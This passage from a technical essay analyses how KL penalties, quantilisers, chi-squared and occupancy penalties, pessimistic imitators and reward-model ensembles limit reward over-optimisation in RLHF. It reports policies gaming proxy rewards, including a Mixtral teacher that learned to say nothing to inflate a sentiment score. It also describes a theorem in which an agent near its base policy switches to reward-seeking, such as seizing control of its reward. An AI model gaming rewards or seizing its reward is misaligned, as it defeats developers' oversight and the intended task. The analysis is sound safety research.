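| D: a garbled string | 0.0001 × 22,026 = 2.203 | 33.5% | 0.0001 × 54.60 = 0.005 | 0.3% |
| Z | 6.574 | | 1.739 | |

At β = 1, the expected intended reward is 0.289 × 1 + 0.315 × 2 + 0.061 × 0 + 0.335 × (−5), or about −0.76. Training has made the policy much worse than its base, which scored 1.26, and it now produces D about one time in three instead of one in 10,000. At β = 2.5, the expected intended reward is 1.30, just below the peak near β = 2.6. At β = 1.5, it is 1.17, already lower than the base policy's, although the policy produces D only 3% of the time.

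The improvement at the peak is tiny. The careful answer B is worth 2, but its share rises only from 28% to 36%, because an engineer who can adjust only β can't raise B's odds against A much without raising D's far more. B leads A by 1 point and D leads A by 9, so by the formula for the odds, multiplying B's odds by some factor multiplies D's by the ninth power of that factor. Doubling B's odds multiplies D's by 512.

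### The price of a rare output

Suppose that the base policy produces some kind of output with probability p, and a new policy produces it with probability a, keeping everything else in the same proportions. The divergence is

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

If a = 1, the KL divergence reduces to ln(1/p), so making D certain takes ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats is enough to make certain an event that the base policy would produce once in 22,026 attempts, and 20 nats is enough for one in 485 million. The divergence needed grows with the logarithm of the event's rarity, so an event 1,000 times rarer takes only another 6.9 nats.

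Using a rare output only occasionally incurs an even smaller KL penalty. A policy that produces D once in every 100 answers does so 100 times as often as the base, yet its divergence from the base is only 0.036 nats. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence and still produce something rare far more often than the base does.

These figures refer to the divergence over a whole output. Because a language model writes one token at a time, this divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Lambert shows a standard implementation that adds up the policy's log probabilities for all the tokens it generated and subtracts the reference model's sum for the same tokens.

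A small average KL per token can add up to a large total. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer totals 10 nats, enough to turn a 1-in-22,026 event into a certainty. A 2,000-token answer totals 100 nats, enough to do the same for an event with a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³. The average also doesn't show where in the answer the policy departed from its base. Suppose the base policy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting the garbled string and always finishes it once started. A policy that always produces the string then differs from the base only at the first token. The divergence is 9.2 nats there and zero afterwards, which averages 0.046 nats per token over 200 tokens. A mild change of style throughout the answer could have the same average.

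Dividing the penalty by the answer's length also weakens it. For 200-token answers, a penalty of 2.5 per nat of average per-token KL equals a penalty of 0.0125 per nat of total KL. With a penalty that weak, the best policy in the example produces D almost every time.

### When errors have heavy tails

In the example, a sufficiently large β keeps D rare because D's score never exceeds 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors in the reward have no such limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

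The result depends on the tail of the proxy reward's distribution under the base policy, meaning how quickly the chance of a score above x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if this chance shrinks more slowly than the exponential e^(−tx) for every t above zero. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

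The proof constructs these policies by making scores above a high threshold somewhat more common and reducing the probabilities of all other scores by the same factor. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x from 1 upwards. The average score is then 1.5, and the average among outputs that score above a threshold is 1.5 times that threshold.

| Threshold | Base chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
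|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 100 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

In each successive row of the table, the policy behaves more like its base, yet its proxy reward is ten times higher. The outputs above the threshold become rarer, but their scores grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity. This can't happen when the scores have a light tail. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, raising the average by 150 requires a KL divergence of at least 145 nats.

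Kwa and colleagues then assume that the intended reward, which they call true utility, has a light tail under the base policy. In that case, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the base must have nearly the same average utility. The policies in the table would therefore get enormous proxy rewards without being noticeably better than the base policy. This part of the argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of the utility.

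Under other assumptions the penalty works well. If the error and the utility are independent and both have light tails, and the utility has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises the average utility without bound. This result depends heavily on independence, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of utility. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where they do, but are widely spread only among outputs of middling utility. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so selecting for the proxy never gets past middling utility. The four-answer example also breaks independence, but there the largest errors fall on the worst answers, with errors of 0 for A and B, 3 for C and 15 for D.

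Catastrophic Goodhart concerns which policies exist, and training may not find one of them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence grow together as β falls. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare errors more extreme, and offset the extra divergence by making those errors less frequent or its ordinary answers worse. Once the score is large, the policy loses less by giving worse answers.

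Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling scores highly. Using the best one they found in just 1% of answers would raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03, but the string is so improbable that this would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence.

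This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a risk for these two models under ordinary sampling, but weaker evidence about rare outputs. A kind of text with a base probability of one in a million would most likely be missing from 16,000 samples, yet a policy can produce it every time with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues note that their search covered only a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and that a light tail in the reward suggests a light tail in the error but doesn't prove it.

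A light tail also doesn't make a reward model safe. D's score is finite, yet D still makes up a third of the policy's answers at β = 1. Small reward models have led to over-optimisation in experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors and utility are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Korbak and colleagues had credited the penalty with that success. Their reason was that training on reward alone degenerates, while some methods that only minimise a divergence do about as well as RLHF. The two positions are compatible, because Korbak and colleagues are explaining why the text stays fluent and varied, and a policy can write such text while exploiting an error in its reward.

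One remedy is to cap the reward. If we cap all scores in the example at 3, D's share at β = 1 falls to 0.05% and the intended reward rises to 1.38. However, a rare answer that deserved a 10 would also score only 3. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits do have heavy tails. With capped rewards, the agent would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

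### Capping the increase instead of charging for it

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantiliser, an alternative to a maximiser that strictly limits how much more likely any action can become than under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, illustrates the need for such a limit with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. As *when to use quantilization* defines it, a q-quantiliser ranks the base distribution's actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it behaves like the base policy restricted to the best-scoring tenth of its outputs.

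The quantiliser divides each base probability in the top fraction by q and sets the rest to zero, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose each output does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative. The expected harm is the sum of each output's probability times its harm, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1/q. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful or how harmful they are.

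In the four-answer example, the top 30% of the base policy's outputs by proxy reward consists of D, C and B, whose base probabilities add up to 0.30. Dividing each probability by 0.30 gives shares of 0.03% for D, 6.6% for C and 93.3% for B. The intended reward is 0.933 × 2 − 0.0003 × 5, or about 1.87, close to the 2 that B alone would earn. With q = 0.03, the top slice contains all of D and C but only a little of B, so the shares become 0.3%, 66.3% and 33.3%, and the intended reward falls to about 0.65.

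Both results fit the guarantee. The base policy's average gap of 0.0612 between proxy and intended reward comes entirely from C and D. Both are in the top slice at both settings, so quantilising multiplies the gap by exactly 1/q, to 0.20 at q = 0.3 and 2.04 at q = 0.03. D, the unlabelled string, stays rare at both settings. The harm at q = 0.03 comes almost entirely from C, which labellers misjudged and which is common enough to fill most of a narrow slice.

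The quantiliser with q = 0.3 has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the base. A policy trained with a KL penalty reaches the same divergence at β of about 1.12, where it produces D about 17% of the time and has an intended reward of about 0.3. The two policies are very different in quality, so KL divergence alone doesn't show whether a policy has stayed within the settled region.

A quantiliser uses only the order of the scores, so raising D's score from 10 to 10 million would not change any output's probability. Best-of-n sampling also limits the effect of an extreme score, because keeping the best of n draws can make an output at most n times as likely as under the base distribution. That is why D reached only 1% at n = 100 in the earlier table.

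Limiting the harm a policy can do does not guarantee that it will improve on the base policy. Kwa and colleagues also study selecting outputs that score above a threshold, which closely resembles quantilising with a small q. If the errors are independent of utility and have much heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, outputs pass because of their errors rather than their utility, and their average utility returns to the base policy's.

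The guarantee also requires the base policy's expected hidden cost to be small. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the base copies a human teacher. Teachers may forget to include some failures in their reward function, but they are less likely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Flaws in the base policy weaken this assumption, and a quantiliser also multiplies their cost. To make certain of getting an excellent answer that has a base probability of 0.0001, q would have to be 0.0001, which allows every hidden cost to grow 10,000-fold.

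### Chi-squared penalties

Between a KL penalty and a strict cap lies a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, written χ²:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]²

A policy that always produces an output of base probability p has a χ² divergence of 1/p − 1 from the base distribution. For D that is 9,999, compared with a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. The two measures use different units, but χ² divergence grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, while KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

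Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² measures what an engineer wants to know, namely how far a reward model's accuracy on base outputs carries over to the policy's outputs. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on output y. The policy's average error is the base policy's average of |e(y)| weighted by π(y)/π₀(y). A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

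average error under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²) × mean squared error under π₀]

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between scores, which are all that preference labels constrain. No similar bound holds for the KL divergence in general, because it can stay small even when rare outputs become far more likely.

The best policy under a penalty of β/2 times χ² is also simple. As long as the result is nowhere negative, the penalty multiplies each base probability by

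1 + [r(y) − r̄]/β

where r̄ is the average proxy reward under the base policy. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Huang and colleagues show that if scores span a range R, the largest multiplier is roughly 1 + R/β with a χ² term and can reach about exp(R/β) with KL alone. In the four-answer example, with r̄ = 1.32 and β = 1, D's multiplier is 9.7, against 3,350 under the KL penalty. D then appears in 0.1% of answers, and the intended reward is 1.41.

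The same β means different things under different penalties, so it is fairer to compare them when they let D through equally often:

| Policy | Multiplier on D | Chance of D | Chance of C | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 1.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 2.5 | 31 | 0.31% | 3.8% | 1.30 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.32 | 28 | 0.28% | 12.4% | 1.73 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.03 | 33 | 0.33% | 66.3% | 0.65 |
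| Quantiliser, q = 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.03% | 6.6% | 1.87 |

With D at about 0.3%, the χ² penalty lets the policy favour B over A, but the KL penalty barely does. The χ² policy also produces C three times as often as the KL policy does, because C's high score comes from its labels and its base probability isn't especially low.

Huang and colleagues construct a case that closely matches the definition of an unsettled pair. The base policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled comparisons, and otherwise gives a worthless answer. On one reading, the first rare answer is worth 1 and the second 0, and on the other these values are swapped. For large n, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in any comparison. Both readings then fit the labels equally well, and training may settle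 on the wrong one.

When n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, the KL-penalised policy based on the wrong reading gives the worthless rare answer about half the time, which halves its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.25. Huang and colleagues' method, which combines a χ² term with a KL term, gives that answer at most about 1.4% of the time. A larger β would make the KL-penalised policy safer, but would also limit how much it favours the safe answer over the ordinary worthless one. When each method uses its best β, the KL method's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than the other method's as n grows.

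Neither method identifies which reading is right. The χ² term works because both disputed answers are rare, so the policy can't put much probability on either. Huang and colleagues guarantee that the trained policy will do nearly as well as any policy that the base covers well, but the guarantee doesn't extend to policies built from answers the base almost never gives. It also assumes that labellers' choices follow the intended reward apart from random Bradley–Terry noise, and the labels on C violate that assumption.

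### Situations as well as actions

A robot or software agent makes a series of choices, and each choice affects the situations it meets later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that a policy can stay close to its base in every choice and still end up in situations the base would never reach. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to people with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on saving money. The trained policy gives only slightly less insulin than the base at each step, but over time the patients' glucose levels move far outside the healthy range.

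Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations and actions it encounters over time, with later steps counting for less. This penalty responds directly to the abnormal glucose levels. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum improvement. In ordinary RLHF the model gives one complete response and the episode ends, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They expected the two to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools.

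They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
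| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not run |

Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every setting. Penalising actions gave no real improvement on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose settings, but penalising occupancy improved on it in all four settings where the two penalties differ. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In RLHF, χ² led by 0.13, which is less than the spread between runs under the KL penalty. In the pandemic setting, the best result with any penalty was −10.24, from a KL penalty on situations, still far below the −2.65 from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty strength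 by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe. This is less of a problem for the χ² and occupancy penalties, which worked over a wider range of strengths.

Their theory assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. If ρ is this correlation, and we measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then

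gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In the four-answer example, ρ is 0.61. For the χ² policy at β = 1, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.08 in intended reward, and the actual gain is 0.15. For the KL policy at β = 1, χ² is above 1,100 and the formula gives no guarantee. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

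The correlation ρ depends on what D is worth. If D is worth −5, it is too rare to affect ρ much. If D were worth −180, for instance because the garbled string was a command that deleted the user's files, ρ would fall to zero and the guarantee would no longer hold. An auditor who estimated ρ from 1,000 of the base policy's answers would probably never see D, and would report nearly the same positive correlation in both cases.

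## When the base policy is only a prediction of a trusted one

Keeping a policy close to its base protects people only as far as the base behaves well. In RLHF, designers trust the demonstrators who wrote the example answers or, more loosely, the people who wrote the pretraining text. The base policy is a network that has learned to predict what those people would write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to the prediction while behaving in ways that those people never would.

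### Close to the model, far from the people

In their simplest example, which involves a single choice, the demonstrators never take some forbidden action, a predictor gives it a probability of 1%, and the policy copies the predictor exactly. Then KL(policy‖predictor) is zero. KL(demonstrators‖predictor) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the predictor looks excellent. But KL(policy‖demonstrators) is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the demonstrators never do. If the predictor gave the action a probability of one in a million, it would look even better, but KL(policy‖demonstrators) would still be infinite.

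The two directions differ because a KL divergence averages over the choices of the first distribution. Standard training on demonstrations reduces KL(demonstrators‖predictor), which mostly penalises the predictor for giving low probability to what people did, and barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things they never do. If the trusted authors would never write D, the garbled string, a base policy that gives it one chance in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001 nats to KL(authors‖base). For a policy that always writes D, KL(policy‖base) is 9.2 nats, while KL(policy‖authors) is infinite.

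Engineers can sometimes keep the divergence small in the other direction, KL(student‖teacher), but they need more than examples of the teacher's behavior. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) proves how closely a student model can match a teacher by this measure. It assumes that at each step the teacher reveals at least the probability it gave to the observed action, which a model can report but a human demonstrator can't. The guarantees also require a finite divergence from every candidate student to the teacher, which rules out any candidate that sometimes does what the teacher never does.

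### How a predictor makes room for reward-seeking

Cohen and colleagues prove their main theorem for an idealised predictor, Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the demonstrators' actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of programs that predicted the demonstrations well, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

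Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first time an agent's next action would send an email to the White House. Take any program s that models the demonstrators. We can write another program, s′, that acts like s until E happens, then searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target and follows that policy from then on. Compared with s, s′ needs extra code to describe E, the reward function and a number that determines when the search stops, plus a fixed amount of code for the search itself.

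Suppose the extra code takes 100 bits. Then s′ starts with at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight of s. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no demonstration before E can change the ratio of their weights. Every program has such a partner, and together the partners hold at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's total weight. After E, the partners all predict the same reward-seeking policy.

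The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio between the two can't exceed 100 bits (about 69 nats), and neither can its average, the KL divergence. In general, the divergence in bits is at most the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the event, the reward function and the stopping number, plus the fixed length of the search code.

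That amount is the total for all the agent's remaining actions, however many there are. Spread over a million further actions, 69 nats is less than 0.0001 nats per action. The agent can also use none of its allowance by imitating its base until a suitable event occurs, and then switch. An agent whose allowance exceeds the bound can earn nearly the maximum reward, even if the demonstrators would never have acted as it does.

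To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues need an assumption beyond the theorem. They assume that the agent can get near-maximal reward permanently only by unsafe means, such as taking control of how its reward is set, which they consider fairly plausible for a very capable agent in the real world. The result matters most for long-lived agents with a large total allowance. An allowance of 20 nats is probably too small for it to apply, because that is about 29 bits, or four characters of program text, and a description of an event, a reward function and a search would be longer.

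### Why more demonstrations barely help

The number of demonstrations the imitator has seen doesn't appear in the bound. More demonstrations help only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's last month with that in a baby's second month. They prove that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

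The proof uses the time step: "It is now step T" describes an event that has never happened before, and some very large numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. This leaves open how long the agent would have to wait, since it may never reach step 10¹⁰⁰. But ordinary numbers also have descriptions short enough for the argument to work sooner. Naming any one of the first trillion steps takes about 40 bits, plus a small overhead to mark where the number ends. Ten times as much history adds only 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, to that description.

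### The sceptic's question at the anchor

The programs s and s′ agree outside E, just as plus and quus agree on numbers below 57. Designers who use the anchor to avoid asking what reward D deserves now depend on what the demonstrators would do in a situation that no demonstration covers, and that is also a rule someone has to extend from finitely many examples.

A Bayesian imitator spreads its weight over both continuations, giving less to the longer program. This is sensible for prediction, since s′ hardly affects the average. But an optimiser can make the unlikely continuation likely whenever the reward for it is high enough. The preference for short programs also needs a justification. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) acknowledge in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the programming language affects which programs are short, and that there are no clear criteria for choosing a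 language.

People disagree about whether behaviour is harder to extrapolate than reward. On LessWrong, under a post that shares the paper's title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another thought reward extrapolates further, because people can confidently approve of winning a chess game or curing malaria even when the steps resemble nothing they would have done themselves. The answer seems to vary by case. It is easier to say that no demonstrator would write D than to say what score D should get, but it is easier to score a malaria cure than to say whether a demonstrator would have taken the steps that led to it.

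### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model played both teacher and student in a conversation, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher's side. After each student reply, a separate sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

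The base model also served as the policy the agent was kept close to. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, as in ordinary RLHF, but found it hard to tune. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a policy whose total divergence in each episode could not exceed a set budget. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

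The trained teachers learned to say nothing. When the student also says nothing, the classifier treats the empty reply as neutral and gives it 0.5. Silence raises the total reward because it leaves room for more turns. If a silent exchange took 8 tokens, for instance, 32 would fit into an episode and earn 16 points, whereas six 40-token exchanges with perfectly happy replies would earn 6. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns, while with 10 nats it kept up the silence only some of the time.

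Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. Its preference rates had margins of error of up to about five percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat teacher | base, 84.7% | base, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat teacher | base, 88.7% | base, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

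They also retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, so allowing less divergence per token on average didn't keep the teacher closer to normal conversation.

The result supports the theory only if the base model overestimates how often people stay silent like this. Even with a base model that copied the demonstrators perfectly, a 10-nat budget would allow the silence if one in 22,000 real conversations went that way. Cohen and colleagues find even that rate implausible for a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". That is reasonable, but they didn't measure the rate, and text from the internet may include blank templates and broken transcripts. If it does,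 the base model may have predicted its data quite accurately, and the problem would be that the data includes text designers shouldn't trust.

The behaviour was also bad rather than catastrophic, since a silent teacher would probably seem condescending but wouldn't escape anyone's control. The experiment also did not test the theory's premise that policies close to the maximum reward are simple *because* they are close to the maximum. Silence was simple and probably earned the most reward available, but it would be simple under any reward. The experiment does support the claim that an optimiser can, with only a small departure from the base distribution, push a predictive model into a simple pattern that the model then continues by itself.

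### Networks that are too sure of themselves

The idealised imitator keeps too many possibilities open in new situations, but real networks can keep too few. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy expert demonstrations of physical tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each situation, the network predicted a bell curve over actions. Its variance should grow in situations the demonstrations don't cover, but it collapsed almost to zero there. The training objective rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations, not for being uncertain elsewhere.

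A KL penalty then holds the policy to a guess that no data supports. Suppose the policy's preferred action differs from the base policy's by 0.5, and the policy's own standard deviation is 0.1. If the base policy's standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. If the base policy's standard deviation has collapsed to 0.01, the divergence is about 1,300 nats, although nothing has been learned about the right action. Rudner and colleagues show that the training signal also becomes extremely large as the variance shrinks, which made learning slow and unstable in their experiments.

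Setting a minimum variance keeps the numbers from becoming extremely large, but it doesn't show where the base policy's predictions are only guesses. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, and training improved substantially. The Gaussian process needs a measure of which situations are similar, so the designers still have to supply an assumption about how the demonstrations apply to new cases. The finding concerns bell curves over physical movements, and a language model's probabilities over tokens may not fail in the same way. Still, it means that a base policy's confidence is poor evidence that the demonstrators would agree with it.

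### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the policy to a different kind of imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed earlier. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a demonstrator to choose. Suppose there are two plausible models, the first with nine times the weight of the second:

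| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Careful answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take control of the reward | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.10 |

A policy that always takes the third action has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from the weighted average. The divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite for any policy that gives that action nonzero probability.

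If the true model of the demonstrators is in the plausible set, the imitator's probability for each action, which is the lowest in that set, is never above the true one. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger log ratio, so KL(policy‖imitator) is at least as large as KL(policy‖demonstrators). A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrators. Ordinary imitation left this direction of the divergence uncontrolled. The bound protects as well as anchoring to the demonstrators themselves would, but no better, since a rare human lapse can still become common.

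The imitator ranks models by weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This guarantee requires the true model to be among the hypotheses, the same realisability assumption used in KWIK learning. Choosing α also requires estimating the true model's starting weight without knowing which model is true.

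Asking for help takes up the demonstrators' time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probability of asking at each step, summed over an unlimited future, have a finite expected total. Requests must therefore become rare in the long run, but the bound on that total can be enormous. They simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using about half a million possible models of the agent and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. About three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

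The method also needs a policy that can decline to act, because the plausible models may disagree so much that no action has a usable probability. The biggest obstacle is computation, since nobody knows how to find the plausible models among all programs, or how to approximate that set well for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

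### Versions that need less computation

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replace the set of plausible models with a measure of distance between situations. Their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall relative to the mentor and how often it asks both tend to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. No earlier method had such a guarantee for an unlimited number of situations without assuming that the agent could recover from its errors or start again.

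The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation grows. With n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With 10 dimensions, halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes about four million times as many steps. The agent also relies on the distance measure to recognise that a situation is new, so it won't ask if the measure places a situation after E close to one before it.

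*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that works with existing models if users can sample from them and read off their probabilities. The sampler picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It then averages the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to this output, divides by the average of all k, and accepts the output with probability equal to this ratio. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. Its risk of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

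For example, suppose one of three models produces a hidden security flaw half the time, while the other two do so one time in a million. Picking a model at random would produce the flaw in about 17% of answers. With s = 2 and R = 10, consensus sampling produces it at most once in 100,000 answers. With s = 1, the sampler uses only the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does, but a single bad model can make it abstain every time.

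Abstention may be common anyway, because even harmless language models can give very different probabilities to the same long text. If the overlap between them is only 1%, the sampler abstains about 90% of the time at R = 10. Kalai and colleagues tested the sampler on artificial distributions and image generation, not as an anchor for reinforcement learning. It also can't remove a mistake the models share. If every available model learned from similar text and overestimates how often teachers fall silent, they will all give silence too high a probability, and the sampler will treat it as safe.

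## Using the reward model's own uncertainty to mark the boundary

A KL penalty treats an output as doubtful when the base policy rarely writes it, so it discourages good rare answers along with garbled ones. Engineers can instead lower the reward wherever the reward model's estimate is uncertain, and leave the policy unpenalized elsewhere. The most common measure of this uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels with different random choices.

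### Turning disagreement into a lower score

Suppose that an ensemble has k members and that member i gives output y the score rᵢ(y). Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

mean(y) = (1/k) Σ rᵢ(y)

lowest(y) = the smallest of r₁(y), …, rₖ(y)

penalised(y) = mean(y) − λ × (1/k) Σ [rᵢ(y) − mean(y)]²

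The last formula subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, so an output loses more reward the more the members disagree about it. The mean gives little protection against overrating, because one member's enormous score can raise it even if all the others are right. Using the lowest score avoids overrating an output as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it.

If we treat each member as one reading of the labels, the ranking of two outputs is settled when every member ranks y above y′. Taking the lowest score preserves that ranking, because the member that gives y its lowest score gives y′ an even lower one. The variance penalty can reverse it. Suppose two members score y at 2 and 8, and both score y′ at 1. With λ = 0.5, y gets 5 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5 and y′ gets 1, so training favors y′ even though both members ranked it lower.

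All these formulas except the mean also need the members' scores to share a common zero, because preference labels don't determine what constant each member adds to its scores for a prompt. Suppose one member scores answers A, B and D at 1, 2 and 10, and another scores them at 101, 102 and 90. The second member ranks D, the garbled string, well below the plain answer A. But the lowest scores are 1, 2 and 10, all from the first member, so the second member's low ranking of D has no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each labelled pair towards a sum of zero.

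### Pessimism

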